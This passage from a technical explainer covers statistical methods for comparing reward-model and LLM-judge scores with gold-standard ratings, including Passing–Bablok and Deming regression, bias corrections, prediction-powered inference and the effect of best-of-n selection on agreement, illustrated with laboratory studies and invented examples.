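Linnet's assumption that error is proportional to the score suits few rewards. Many reward-model scores have no meaningful zero, so their error can't be meaningfully expressed as a percentage of the score. On a rubric from 0 to 10, raters probably disagree most in the middle, where ratings can vary in both directions. Ratings near 0 may vary less because the scale ends there, so a method that gave them the most weight because they are small would do so for the wrong reason. A developer with repeated ratings of each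 response can instead plot the variance of those ratings against their average and base the weights on the observed relationship.

### Passing–Bablok regression

Deming regression works with squared distances, so a few wild scores can move the line. In *A new biometrical procedure for testing the equality of measurements* (1983), Passing and Bablok proposed an alternative that needs no particular distribution for the samples or the errors. It also gives the same line whichever method goes on which axis. In outline:

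1. Draw a line through every pair of points and calculate its slope.
2. Sort the slopes and take their median, shifted upwards by the number of slopes below −1.
3. Calculate P − bG for every response, and use the median as the intercept.

Here are five invented responses:

| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold score | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5.5 | 9 |
| Proxy score | 3.0 | 4.8 | 5.0 | 4.2 | 7.4 |

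The points form ten pairs, with slopes of −1.60, −0.40, 0.20, 0.34, 0.52, 0.60, 0.63, 0.67, 0.90 and 0.91. The ordinary median is 0.56, the midpoint of the fifth and sixth slopes. Because one slope is below −1, the method shifts the median up one place, to the midpoint of the sixth and seventh slopes. This gives an estimated slope of 0.61. The intercept is 1.87.

The slope of −1.60 comes from C and D, which have nearly the same gold score. Small errors in such pairs produce very steep lines that can slope up or down. The shift counts steep downward slopes among the highest instead of the lowest, on the assumption that their direction is accidental.

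The cut-off of −1 makes sense only if the true slope is near 1. *Equivariant Passing–Bablok regression in quasilinear time* (Raymaekers and Dufey, 2022) describes a later form for methods on different scales, which takes the median of the absolute slopes. This form also gives 0.61 for the five responses, and it tolerates outliers in up to about 29% of the data. The number of pairs grows from 4,950 for 100 responses to about 5 billion for 100,000, but the paper provides an algorithm that avoids listing them all.

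Hawkins and Kraker demonstrate this resistance to outliers by corrupting two samples in a standard dataset of 100. The weighted Deming slope fell from 1.030 to 1.003, while the Passing–Bablok slope fell only from 1.034 to 1.031. In their simulations with clean data, however, Passing–Bablok would have needed roughly 11% to 44% more samples to estimate the slope as precisely as the best possible method.

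The standard version also assumes that the pairs of scores are independent. *Method comparison with repeated measurements* (Baumdicker and Holker, 2019) extends it to groups of repeated measurements. A developer would need this extension if she scored each response several times with both methods.

### The hidden error ratio

Passing–Bablok regression makes an assumption about the error ratio, although users don't have to enter one in the software. Analyse-it's *Passing-Bablok regression* states that the ratio of the error variances should remain proportional to the square of the slope. For the scale-invariant form, Raymaekers and Dufey require the ratio of the errors' standard deviations to equal the slope.

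The invented example happens to meet this condition. The proxy's error is 0.6 times the gold standard's, and the slope is also 0.6. Now let the proxy's random error have a standard deviation of 1.2 and leave everything else alone. With many responses, the methods tend to these slopes:

| Method | Proxy error 0.6 | Proxy error 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression on gold scores | 0.48 | 0.48 |
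| Deming, correct ratio (0.36 or 1.44) | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Deming, ratio of 1 | 0.54 | 0.65 |
| Passing–Bablok, 1983 form | 0.57 | 0.71 |
| Passing–Bablok, scale-invariant form | 0.60 | 0.76 |

For normally distributed scores, the scale-invariant slope tends to the proxy's standard deviation divided by the gold standard's. Extra noise in the proxy widens the spread of its scores, which raises the slope even if the proxy is no more sensitive to quality. Taffé and colleagues found the same weakness in the Bland–Altman plot.

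If the proxy is pure noise with the same mean and standard deviation as the gold scores, both forms of Passing–Bablok tend to a slope of 1 and an intercept of 0, which a laboratory would read as perfect agreement. MedCalc's *Passing Bablok regression* warns that the method doesn't work when the correlation is low, and reports a rank correlation to check whether the method is valid.

MedCalc also tests for linearity by checking whether points above and below the line are well mixed or come in long runs, as they would if the true relationship were curved. A significant result means Passing–Bablok regression isn't applicable. A nonsignificant result shows only that a straight line is plausible, not that the two methods agree.

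### How laboratories read the intervals

Laboratories usually report fixed bias (often called constant bias) if the 95% confidence interval for the intercept excludes 0. They report proportional bias if the interval for the slope excludes 1.

Dündar, Özbek Kurtul and colleagues (2026), in *Method Comparison of Three Automated D-Dimer Assays*, applied these rules to a blood test that helps doctors rule out dangerous clots. They ran samples from 81 patients on three hospital analysers and fitted Passing–Bablok lines:

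| Comparison | Intercept (95% interval) | Slope (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Tokra against Sysmex | 8.70 (−30.48 to 49.97) | 0.545 (0.450 to 0.645) |
| VIDAS against Sysmex | 3.79 (−37.46 to 39.92) | 1.011 (0.892 to 1.135) |
| VIDAS against Tokra | 22.56 (−83.85 to 97.78) | 1.624 (1.236 to 2.188) |

Tokra has a proportional bias relative to both of the other analysers, but no comparison shows a significant fixed bias. When Sysmex reads 500 nanograms per millilitre, the usual cut-off, the line predicts a Tokra reading of about 281. Tokra wouldn't be expected to reach 500 until Sysmex read about 900. For 21 of the 81 patients, the three analysers didn't all give the same result at the cut-off.

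None of the analysers is a true reference, so the slope of 0.545 doesn't show which one is wrong. The slope also depends on the hidden assumption about errors. D-dimer is a mixture of fragments of different sizes, and the analysers use antibodies that bind to different parts of them. One patient's sample can therefore read consistently high on one machine, much as one judge can consistently favour a particular response, and repeated runs wouldn't reveal this error.

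The comparison of VIDAS with Sysmex passes both rules, but passing is weak evidence of agreement. Cesana and Antonelli (2025), in *Requiem for the Passing–Bablok nonparametric regression*, object that the rules start from an assumption of agreement, which a small or noisy study will usually fail to overturn. They argue that a laboratory should instead assume disagreement and require the whole interval to lie within limits chosen in advance. With limits of 0.95 and 1.05, the interval from 0.892 to 1.135 would fail. In their simulations, Passing–Bablok intervals were generally too wide to fit within sensible limits.

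The objection also applies to a judge. Suppose a proxy has a true slope of 0.9 and correlates with the gold standard at 0.80. A Deming fit to 100 responses would typically give a confidence interval for the slope of about 0.77 to 1.03. Because that interval includes 1, a developer following the usual rule would report no proportional bias. A typical interval would exclude 1 only with about 175 responses or more.

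A device with significant bias can also still be useful for screening. Guzmán-Aquino, Rivera-Sánchez and colleagues (2026), in *Analytical Agreement and Diagnostic Performance of a Commercial Point-of-Care Lipid Testing System*, compared a portable cholesterol device with a laboratory analyser in 120 people. Nearly all of the device's measures showed both fixed and proportional bias, yet it detected 94% to 98% of abnormal results, depending on the measure. They call its diagnostic performance "excellent", which seems generous because its specificity was as low as 68% for some measures.

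### A pooled fit and its parts

Candeloro, Ghidini Begliardi and colleagues (2025), in *Comprehensive Agreement Analysis of Colorimetric and Turbidimetric Total Protein Assays*, compared two ways of measuring protein in the fluid around the brain and spinal cord. They fitted a Deming line to all 161 samples, then separate lines to the samples in the normal range and those above it, as measured by the older method.

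| Samples | Intercept in mg/L (95% interval) | Slope (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| All 161 | −18.57 (−58.71 to 21.58) | 1.025 (0.942 to 1.108) |
| Normal range, up to 500 mg/L (97) | −41.28 (−75.02 to −7.54) | 1.093 (1.002 to 1.183) |
| Above 500 mg/L (64) | −23.80 (−105.4 to 57.81) | 1.027 (0.916 to 1.139) |

The pooled fit shows no significant bias, while the fit to the normal range shows both fixed and proportional bias. Splitting the range is a good idea, and a developer who cares most about one part of the scale should do the same, but the result here is fragile.

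The researchers sorted the samples by the older method's readings, which can distort a Deming slope. A sample whose true value is just above the cut-off enters the normal group only if its error is negative, so the errors within that group depend on the true values. If the developer in the invented example fitted a Deming line only to responses with gold scores below 5, she would get a slope of 0.88 and an intercept of 1.3 instead of 0.6 and 2, even with the correct ratio.

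The finding in the normal range has the same direction, with a higher slope and a lower intercept. Ordinary regression of the newer method on the older one isn't affected by this kind of sorting, and the published standard deviations and correlation give an ordinary slope of 0.95, which is below 1 rather than above it. Some real bias may remain, but these data don't establish it. Sorting by a separate measurement, such as another rater's scores, would avoid the problem.

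The intercept is also easy to misread. The 41.28 mg/L is the predicted difference for a sample with no protein, although Candeloro and colleagues describe it as the bias in the normal range. Their line predicts that the newer method will read about 13 mg/L lower at 300 mg/L and about 5 mg/L higher at 500 mg/L. The average difference in this group was under 8 mg/L. Similarly, the invented proxy has an intercept of 2 although its scores are right on average.

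It is usually more helpful to report the bias at the score where someone will make a decision. With 100 responses, a Deming fit to the invented example would typically put the intercept between 1.5 and 2.5 and the slope between 0.51 and 0.69. At a cut-off of 7, the same fit would put the proxy 0.8 points too low, with an interval from about 0.56 to 1.04. This interval is narrower than the intercept's because 7 is near the middle of the data, while the intercept describes responses of quality 0, which are rare.

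An intercept of 0 and a slope of 1 wouldn't make two methods interchangeable either. Buczinski notes that interchangeable ("parallel") measurements must have equal error variances as well as equal means. A proxy with that intercept and slope would pass both laboratory rules even if its random error were very large.

### Fitting the line to rewards

These methods are routine in laboratories but rare in AI research, and there seems to be no published study that fits a Deming or Passing–Bablok line to a reward model's scores.

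The closest related work is a labour economics paper, *Measuring What Cannot Be Surveyed* (2026), in which two Anthropic models, Haiku and Sonnet, scored the same occupations on a characteristic that nobody can observe directly. The paper used the variance of the differences between their scores to estimate that random error would shrink a regression slope to 0.88 of its true value. Using each model's scores to correct for error in the other's then raised the coefficient for predicting wages from 0.080 to 0.100.

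The paper says the factor of 0.88 predicts exactly this, but dividing 0.080 by 0.88 gives only 0.091. The larger problem is the assumption that the two models' errors are independent. If both models make the same error on an occupation, it doesn't appear in their difference, and neither the factor nor the wage correction accounts for it.

Errors that the proxy shares with the gold standard cause a related problem. Suppose human raters and the proxy both give the same bonus to confident prose, which accounts for half of the raters' error variance, and the proxy's own error is unchanged. Comparing raters with one another, and separately trained reward models with one another, would miss the shared part and give a ratio of 0.36 / 0.5 = 0.72. Deming regression would then give a slope of 0.65 instead of 0.6, because the line would partly describe how each score responds to confidence. *CARE* (2026)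 similarly argues that when several judges are combined, hidden influences other than quality can affect all their scores, and a model that allows for only one common factor can weight the judges wrongly.

A length bias can hide compression even more effectively. Suppose half of the responses are long, with an average true quality of 6, and the short ones average 4, while the overall standard deviation is still 2. If the invented proxy gives every long response an extra point, a Deming fit with a ratio of 0.36 gives a slope of 0.76, because the bonus goes mostly to better responses. Within each length group, the slope is still 0.6. Fitting separate lines to long and short responses would reveal both biases. Since length isn't one of the two scores, this split doesn't cause the distortion found in the protein study.

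The relationship may also be curved. A proxy might follow quality closely among poor responses but hardly distinguish good ones from excellent ones. If its score rose by 1 for each point of quality up to 5 and by 0.2 for each point above that, a straight line fitted to the invented example's range would have a slope of about 0.6. For a policy that improved from quality 7 to 9, the line would predict a gain of 1.2 proxy points, but the actual gain would be 0.4. Plotting the residuals can reveal the curve, but noisy ratings make it hard to see unless the sample includes many good responses.

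According to *Regression dilution bias*, the classical model also requires errors unrelated to the true values, but on a rating scale with fixed ends, errors at either end can only go inwards. This compresses the gold scores. If they rose by only 0.9 for each point of true quality, a correct Deming fit of the invented proxy against them would give a slope of 0.6 / 0.9 = 0.67 instead of 0.6.

Whole-number ratings are a particular problem for Passing–Bablok regression because they produce so many ties. Raymaekers and Dufey explain that a pair with the same gold score but different proxy scores pushes the slope up, while a pair with the same proxy score but different gold scores pushes it down. Suppose people use five rating levels equally often, and a judge gives a 3 to everything people rate 1 and a 4 to everything else. Excluding pairs tied on both scores, 60% of pairs have the same proxy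 score and therefore a slope of 0. This makes the median slope 0, although ordinary regression gives 0.2.

With coarse ratings, it may be better to report the average difference, which doesn't depend on the error ratio. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tested several judges on ELLIPSE, a set of essays by English learners with human labels for six traits. When one judge, Jev Choice, differed from the human label, it scored lower 99.5% of the time, and it matched the grammar label on only 0.4% of essays. These figures show that the judge is harsh without a regression. It is harder to tell whether it also compresses the scale, because a judge that marks so low can reach the bottom level and have no lower score to give. The labels are rounded averages of two ratings, so the paper also measured the judges' offset against the unrounded averages, in case rounding had created part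 of it.

Attenuation also affects right-or-wrong verdicts, where the two error rates determine the intercept and slope. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives the example of a judge that accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones. Its intercept is 0.3 and its slope is 0.6.

Suppose 80% of the answers are right, and a developer checks this judge against the human reviewer from the earlier example, who accepts 95% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. If the reviewer's errors are independent of the judge's, the judge would seem to accept 41% of wrong answers, because some of the answers the reviewer rejected were right. The apparent slope would be 0.48.

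## How can a biased proxy be corrected?

The simplest correction is to compute the proxy's average difference from the gold standard and subtract it from every proxy score. Many judge models need at least this correction, and each judge needs its own because some are much harsher than others. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compared language models with trained human raters on student essays. The judges differed from one another in average harshness by 15% to 33% of the score range, while pairs of human raters differed by at most 1%.

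The invented proxy's average is already right, but its slope of 0.6 is wrong, so adding an offset would not help. A developer can correct the slope in two ways, which give different results.

### Inverting the line or predicting the gold score

If the developer has estimated the line P = 2 + 0.6T, she can solve it for quality:

R = (P − 2) / 0.6

The corrected score R equals the true quality T plus a random error, so R is right on average at every level of T. The correction is structural because it undoes the relationship that produced the proxy scores.

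She could instead ask what gold score to expect from a response with a given proxy score. The regression of gold scores on proxy scores, with its slope of 1.33, gives the answer:

Q = 5 + 1.33(P − 5)

Q is a predictive correction, and it is right on average at every proxy score.

For example, if a response has a proxy score of 7.4, R is 9 because responses with a gold score of 9 get a proxy score of 7.4 on average. Q is 8.2 because responses with a proxy score of 7.4 have an average gold score of 8.2. Both are correct, but they differ because responses with a gold score of 8 are more common than those with a gold score of 10. A proxy score of 7.4 therefore comes more often from a slightly worse response whose score was raised by random error than from a better one whose score was lowered by it.

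| | Uncorrected P | Structural R | Predictive Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected score for quality 1 | 2.6 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| Expected score for quality 9 | 7.4 | 9.0 | 8.2 |
| Mean squared difference from the gold score | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| Limits of agreement | ±2.77 | ±2.77 | ±2.63 |
| Slope of the differences against the averages | −0.55 | 0 | −0.25 |
| Correlation with the gold score | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
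| Average for a policy with mean quality 8 | 6.8 | 8.0 | 7.4 |

R removes the bias but doesn't bring the scores any closer to the gold scores, because dividing by 0.6 also increases the random error from 0.6 to 1. With a noisier proxy, R would move the scores further from the gold scores. If the proxy's random error had a standard deviation of 1.2, for example, the mean squared difference would rise from 3.1 to 5. Q pulls scores towards the average, which gives the smallest mean squared difference possible for any function of the proxy score.

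Q suits decisions about single responses from the same population as the labelled ones, such as whether to publish an answer. R suits estimates of average quality when that average may have changed. In the last row of the table, a better policy has raised mean quality from 5 to 8, but Q gives an increase of only 2.4 points instead of 3. Q also depends on how much true quality varies across responses. If its standard deviation were 1 instead of 2, the best predictive slope would be 0.83 instead of 1.33, while the formula for R would stay the same.

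Q is easier to fit because it needs only an ordinary regression, while R needs a line that allows for error in both scores. A developer who inverted the ordinary regression line from the previous section, which has a slope of 0.48, would give a response of quality 9 an average score of 10.

Neither correction changes the ranking, because both are rising straight lines. Best-of-n would return the same response with P, R or Q.

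### Hopkins's objection

The Bland–Altman plot is flat for R and slopes downwards for Q, which seems to show that Q is still biased. Hopkins (2004), in *Bias in Bland-Altman but not Regression Validity Analyses*, argues that the plot is at fault. He simulated a manufacturer that calibrates an instrument by regressing a trusted measure on the instrument's raw signal, which is a predictive correction like Q. He then compared the calibrated instrument with the trusted measure on 400 new subjects. A regression of the trusted measure on the instrument's readings had a slope of 1.03, where 1 means no bias. The Bland–Altman plot had a slope of 0.19. (It sloped upwards because he subtracted the instrument's reading from the trusted one.)

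Hopkins explains that the trend appears because, for any given instrument reading, the trusted measure is higher about half the time and lower the other half. The difference between the two and their average both rise and fall with the trusted measure, so the points slope even though the instrument predicts the trusted measure correctly. He concludes that researchers should abandon the plot and use regression.

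Hopkins is right that Q needs no further adjustment as a predictor. But his regression would show no bias in Q and would give R a slope of 0.8, wrongly suggesting that R is biased, when R is right on average at every true quality. Q scores responses of quality 9 at 8.2, so its trend on the plot is at least partly real. The plot is also unreliable as a test of R, which looks flat only because its random error happens to equal the gold standard's. If R had the noisier proxy's random error, it would still be right on average at every quality, but its plot would slope upwards by 0.29. Hopkins ends by recommending a model that relates each measure to an unobserved true value.

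The dispute matters for reward models trained to predict ratings. A model trained with squared error does best by predicting the average rating of the responses it can't tell apart, so its scores shrink towards the mean as Q does. A weaker model's scores shrink more. With the noisier proxy, a response of quality 9 would get a Q of only 7 on average. Even a perfect reward model (P = T) would show a slope of −0.12 on a Bland–Altman plot against one human rater, because the rater's errors spread the ratings more widely than true quality. A downward trend is therefore not enough reason to retrain a reward model.

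Judge models that never trained on the ratings can also have compressed scores. In *MAGIC* (2025), Gemma 3 12B's essay scores stayed near the middle of the scale, while human raters used all of it. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, the judges' regression slopes ran from 0.29 to 0.44, but regressing one human rater's scores on another's gave a slope of only 0.50. According to the paper, this comparison favours the judges, so some of their compression is probably real, but far less than a slope of 0.29 suggests.

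A second rater makes it possible to separate real compression from noise. *LLM Judges as Raters* grouped essays by one rater's score and measured the judge's bias against the other rater's. In the invented example, the proxy gives an average of 6.92 to responses that the first rater scores at 9, an apparent bias of −2.08. The second rater gives the same responses an average of 8.2, which is also their average true quality. The bias measured against the second rater is therefore −1.28, which is the proxy's true bias at that quality. This method works only if the two raters' errors are independent.

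### Curved relationships

Isotonic regression can correct a proxy that tracks quality well among poor responses but barely distinguishes good ones, which a straight line can't do. It fits the closest curve that never goes down. It starts from the average gold score at each proxy score, and merges neighbouring scores wherever the higher one has a lower average. Suppose a judge gave equal numbers of responses a 2, 3, 4 and 5, and people's average ratings for those groups were 2.4, 3.4, 3.2 and 4.5. People rated the 4s lower than the 3s, so both become 3.3.

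Platt scaling is for gold labels that are right or wrong. It turns a proxy score into a probability with an S-shaped curve that has two adjustable numbers, c and d:

Pr(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(cP + d))

If c is 1.5 and d is −9, a score of 5 means an 18% chance of being correct, a score of 6 means 50% and a score of 7 means 82%.

Isotonic regression can fit more shapes but needs more labels. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) combined the verdicts of many judges into probabilities that took only a few distinct values, and isotonic regression memorised the labelled data. The paper recommends a smoother curve called beta calibration, with a mild penalty on its parameters, or Platt scaling when labels are scarce.

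Both methods are predictive, so they shrink scores. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) applied isotonic regression to a jury of three models that scored diagnoses more strictly than expert panels did. The average difference fell to zero, which the method guarantees on the data used to fit it, but the corrected scores covered a narrower range. The paper attributes the narrower range to the correction raising scores while the maximum stayed at 5, though shrinkage may also have contributed.

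Quantile matching restores the range by replacing each proxy score with the gold score at the same percentile. In the invented example, 18.6% of responses have a proxy score above 6.2 and the same share have a gold score above 7, so 6.2 becomes 7. Quantile matching is identical to R here, but only because random error makes up the same share of both scores' variance.

In *Quantiles, Not Points*, Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026) tested 17 corrections on five datasets with ratings from 1 to 5. Quantile matching ranked first overall and cut the typical absolute error from about 0.77 points to 0.53. A correction fitted on 200 labelled examples usually came within about 6% of its best result. No correction worked well on BiGGen Bench, whose rubric changes from item to item, presumably because one curve can't describe a different relationship for each item.

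The median rank correlation between judges and people was 0.494 both before and after correction, so the smaller error doesn't mean that the judges had become better at telling good responses from bad. If the invented proxy were pure noise with the same mean and spread as the gold scores, its mean squared difference from them would be 10. A predictive correction would halve that difference by replacing every score with 5, which gives every response the same score and makes ranking impossible. Subasic and colleagues guard against this by also measuring how far the distribution of corrected scores is from that of human scores, but the noise would pass that test perfectly without any correction. The same caution applies to their finding that correction closed 84% of the gap in error between a small judge, GPT-OSS-20b, and GPT-5.

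### Pass-or-fail verdicts

For pass-or-fail verdicts, the structural correction is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which two epidemiologists published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. It uses the judge's sensitivity (the share of right answers it accepts) and specificity (the share of wrong answers it rejects):

true pass rate = (observed pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

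The judge at the end of the previous section has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7. If it passes 66% of a model's answers, the corrected estimate is (0.66 + 0.7 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.7 − 1) = 0.36 / 0.6, or 60%. This correction is the same operation as R, with an intercept of 0.3 and a slope of 0.6. Without the correction, an improvement from 60% to 90% would look like one from 66% to 84%.

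The denominator, Youden's J, also magnifies uncertainty. Suppose the judge marks 1,000 answers, and the developer estimates its error rates from 100 answers that people labelled right and 100 they labelled wrong. The variance formula in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* gives a 95% interval of about ±10 percentage points around the 60%. If the developer had instead ignored the judge and used human labels on 200 random answers, the interval would have been ±7 points.

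The paper derives when the corrected judge beats human labels alone. If a judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be at least 85% by the paper's formula, even with unlimited verdicts from the judge. None of seven judges met the condition on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two anonymous responses. GPT-4.1-mini did meet it on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

### Averages over many responses

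A developer who wants only an average can avoid modelling the judge's errors altogether. Prediction-powered inference (PPI) takes the proxy's average over all the responses and adds the average error found on a labelled sample:

PPI estimate = average P over all responses + average of (G − P) over labelled responses

Suppose the better policy, with mean quality 8, writes 10,000 responses, and people rate another 100 drawn at random from the same policy. The proxy's average score is 6.8. On the rated responses, the gold score is higher than the proxy score by about 1.2 on average, so the estimate is 8.0. The variance is 1.8 / 10,000 + 2 / 100, which gives an interval of ±0.28. The 100 ratings alone would give ±0.44, and matching PPI without the proxy would take about 250 ratings.

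A refinement called PPI++ adjusts how much weight the proxy gets:

PPI++ estimate = average G over labelled responses + λ × (average P over unlabelled responses − average P over labelled responses)

With λ = 1 this is PPI, and with λ = 0 it ignores the proxy. When there are many unlabelled responses, the λ that minimises the variance is Cov(G, P) / Var(P). In the invented example this is 1.33, the same slope as in Q, and using it shrinks the interval slightly, to ±0.27.

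Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that for pass-or-fail verdicts, PPI has a lower variance than Rogan–Gladen unless the judge is perfect, and that PPI++ with the best λ has the lowest variance possible. They also estimated how often people preferred Claude Opus 4 to each of three other models, using human labels for 10% of the comparisons. The 90% intervals were 0.27 to 0.30 wide for PPI++, 0.35 to 0.44 for PPI and 0.76 to 0.96 for Rogan–Gladen. An interval 0.9 wide covers nearly every possible win rate. Each pair of models had only 41 to 49 human labels, but a standard interval from those labels alone would be about 0.24 to 0.26 wide, narrower than any of these. PPI++ was the best way to use these judges, but they were too weak to add much to the human labels.

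Rogan–Gladen's one advantage is that the developer can reuse the correction on new responses. Suppose half of the labelled answers are right and the judge passes 60% of them, 10 points too many. In a new set, 80% are right and the judge passes 78%. PPI subtracts the same 10 points and gets 68%, while Rogan–Gladen gives (0.78 − 0.3) / 0.6 = 80%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* shows that, of the estimators it compares, only Rogan–Gladen stays unbiased when the true pass rate changes but the judge's error rates don't. PPI needs fresh labels from the responses it is estimating.

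*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that a developer who wants to reuse one model's labels for another in PPI++ has to set λ, the weight on the judge's labels, to 1/J, where J is the judge's sensitivity plus its specificity minus 1. This turns PPI++ into the Rogan–Gladen estimator. For the judge in the example, 1/J is 1.67, but the λ that minimises variance is only about 0.64 when 60% of answers are right. As a judge gets worse, 1/J grows without limit, while the variance-minimising λ falls towards zero and PPI++ relies more on the human labels.

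PPI also extends to more complex averages. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) adapts it to Precision@K, the share of a search engine's top K results that are relevant. For this metric, people label individual documents, but the score is calculated for a whole query.

### Checking a proxy before correcting it

Darmon, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *proxymate*, describe an open-source package from Meta that tests a proxy first and then chooses a correction. Meta's proxies stand in for outcomes that are slow or expensive to measure, such as an expert's decision that an account is a scam. The package has 46 checks on four levels:

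| Level | Question | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| Representativity | Do the labelled items resemble the whole population? | Weight the labelled items |
| Unit | Does the proxy match the trusted outcome on single items? | Subtract the average difference, or use isotonic regression or Platt scaling |
| Estimate | Do both lead to the same average or decision? | PPI |
| Domain | Is the relationship stable across past experiments or periods? | Fit a line to past results and widen the interval |

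Unit-level checks include Bland–Altman limits and Lin's concordance coefficient, along with separate checks of correlation, calibration and ranking. Poor ranking can't be corrected, so a proxy that ranks badly needs to be replaced or retrained.

Darmon and colleagues prove that correcting an adequate proxy can add error. PPI has a lower mean squared error than the uncorrected average only if the size of the bias exceeds σ/√n, where σ is the standard deviation of the differences between proxy and gold scores and n is the number of labelled items. In the invented example with 100 labels, the threshold is 1.41 / 10 = 0.14 points. The proxy's average has no bias on the original responses, and PPI would raise its typical error over 10,000 responses from 0.013 to 0.142 points. On the better policy's responses the bias is −1.2 points, so PPI is clearly worthwhile.

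The theorem is correct but hard to apply, because the developer has to estimate the bias from the same labels. The standard error of that estimate is also σ/√n, so she can't tell a bias just above the threshold from one just below it. If she skips PPI because the estimated bias isn't significant, she repeats the laboratories' mistake of treating a nonsignificant result as agreement. Her interval would also be ±0.026, which is far too narrow if the true bias is 0.1.

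Meta used proxymate on six proxy problems and rejected every candidate proxy in two. The company altered the published figures for confidentiality but says it preserved their relative sizes. One of the two problems was scam detection on a messaging platform, where the labelled accounts came from a review queue full of suspicious ones. Experts judged 31.9% of the labelled accounts to be scams, but weighting the accounts to resemble the whole platform reduced the estimate to 3.0%. PPI without the weights would have given an estimate of 10.7% for one of the proxies, because PPI assumes that the labelled sample is representative. After weighting, the three candidate proxies caught only 17% to 32% of scams. The 3.0% estimate is also uncertain, because a small number of accounts had most of the weight.

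The other rejected proxies measured the quality of advertisements, and would have supplied biased training data for a personalisation model.

A proxy for customers' failure to pay had the opposite result. It failed the unit-level checks of precision, but it got the direction of the effect right in 23 of 27 comparisons from past experiments, and the fitted slope was 0.98. Meta now uses it to decide whether an effect is good or bad, but not to estimate the effect's size.

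### Random error and differential bias

Any correction applied to the whole scale gives two responses with the same proxy score the same corrected score, even if one is much better. It therefore can't remove random error in individual scores. Q's mean squared difference is 1.8, of which 1 comes from the human rater and 0.8 from error in estimating true quality that no function of P can remove.

Running the judge again removes only part of this error. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (Zhang and Martinez, 2026), seven open-weight models judged each of 250 answers ten times. On the set with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, ten verdicts carried as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones, because a model that misjudged an answer once tended to misjudge it again. At the lowest correlation between repeats, 0.50, even unlimited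 runs would be worth only two independent verdicts.

Differential bias also survives the correction, because the formula treats long and short responses alike. Suppose again that the invented proxy gives long responses an extra point, and that half of the responses are long and no better than the short ones. A structural correction with the right slope and average is R = (P − 2.5) / 0.6. On average, it scores a long response of quality 7 at 7.8 and an equally good short one at 6.2, so the correction increases the one-point bonus to 1.67 points.

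*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) gives an invented example in which such a bias hides a real improvement. A student uses a judge that favours longer text to test a plain-writing mode, which makes text shorter. Over 60 items, the judge's scores show no measurable difference. After correction with human labels, the results show that plain writing helps.

Comparing two models is especially risky when the judge's errors depend on which model wrote the answer. Fiedler had judges mark answers to biology questions from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. With Mistral Large as the judge, J was 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's. These are the estimates of Gemma's lead in accuracy:

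| Method | Gemma's lead (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | |
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared error rates | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, separate labels | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

Using the same error rates for both models made a wrong answer worse, because dividing by J magnified the mismatch between the models. PPI++ got the direction right, but even its interval missed the true value. Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model, and weakening the conclusion when J is low or differs between models.

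To remove a differential bias, the correction has to include the feature that causes it. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) predicts gold scores from the judge's score and the response's length together, then applies isotonic regression to the result. Adding length improved the ranking, which a correction based on the proxy score alone can't do.

A more general approach is multicalibration, which requires predictions to be right on average within many overlapping groups, such as long answers or answers from the judge's own model family. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) applies it to judges that predict which of two answers a person would prefer. Multicalibration reduced bias in both the groups the researchers specified and other groups, and made the judges' predictions more accurate.

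Each additional group needs labels, though. If a developer divides 100 labelled responses among ten groups, each group's offset will be uncertain by about 0.9 points either way, given the scatter in the invented example. If the human raters also favour long answers, correcting the proxy towards their ratings will preserve that preference.

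## What happens to agreement when outputs are selected for a high proxy score?

Developers keep or reinforce the responses with high proxy scores. These responses score well partly because they are good and partly because the proxy overrates them, so an agreement study on ordinary responses doesn't measure how closely the proxy matches gold-standard judgments on the selected ones.

### The winner of best-of-16

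Suppose a developer uses the invented proxy for best-of-16 selection. The highest of 16 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so the selected output's expected proxy score is 5 + 1.77 × 1.34 = 7.37. Inverting the bias line gives a quality of (7.37 − 2) / 0.6 = 8.95, but the selected output's true quality averages only 8.16.

The missing 0.79 points are error. The inverted score is the structural correction R, whose random error has a standard deviation of 1. Quality contributes 4 to the variance of R and error contributes 1, so when a response has an above-average R, an expected four fifths of its lead over the mean comes from quality. The winner leads by 3.95 points, so 3.16 of them come from quality.

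Gao and colleagues prove a general version of this. In the notation used here, it is:

expected quality = mean quality + (R − mean quality) × Var(T) / (Var(T) + Var(error))

The fraction is the reliability of the rescaled proxy, just as the ratio that shrank the regression slope from 0.6 to 0.48 was the reliability of the gold standard. Both happen to be 0.8 in the example. If the proxy's random error had a standard deviation of 1.2 instead of 0.6, the fraction would be 0.5. The winner would then have a higher proxy score (8.0) and an inverted score of 10, but a true quality of only 7.5.

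| Responses drawn | Winner's proxy score | Quality from inverting the line | Expected true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| 4 | 6.38 | 7.30 | 6.84 |
| 16 | 7.37 | 8.95 | 8.16 |
| 100 | 8.36 | 10.61 | 9.49 |

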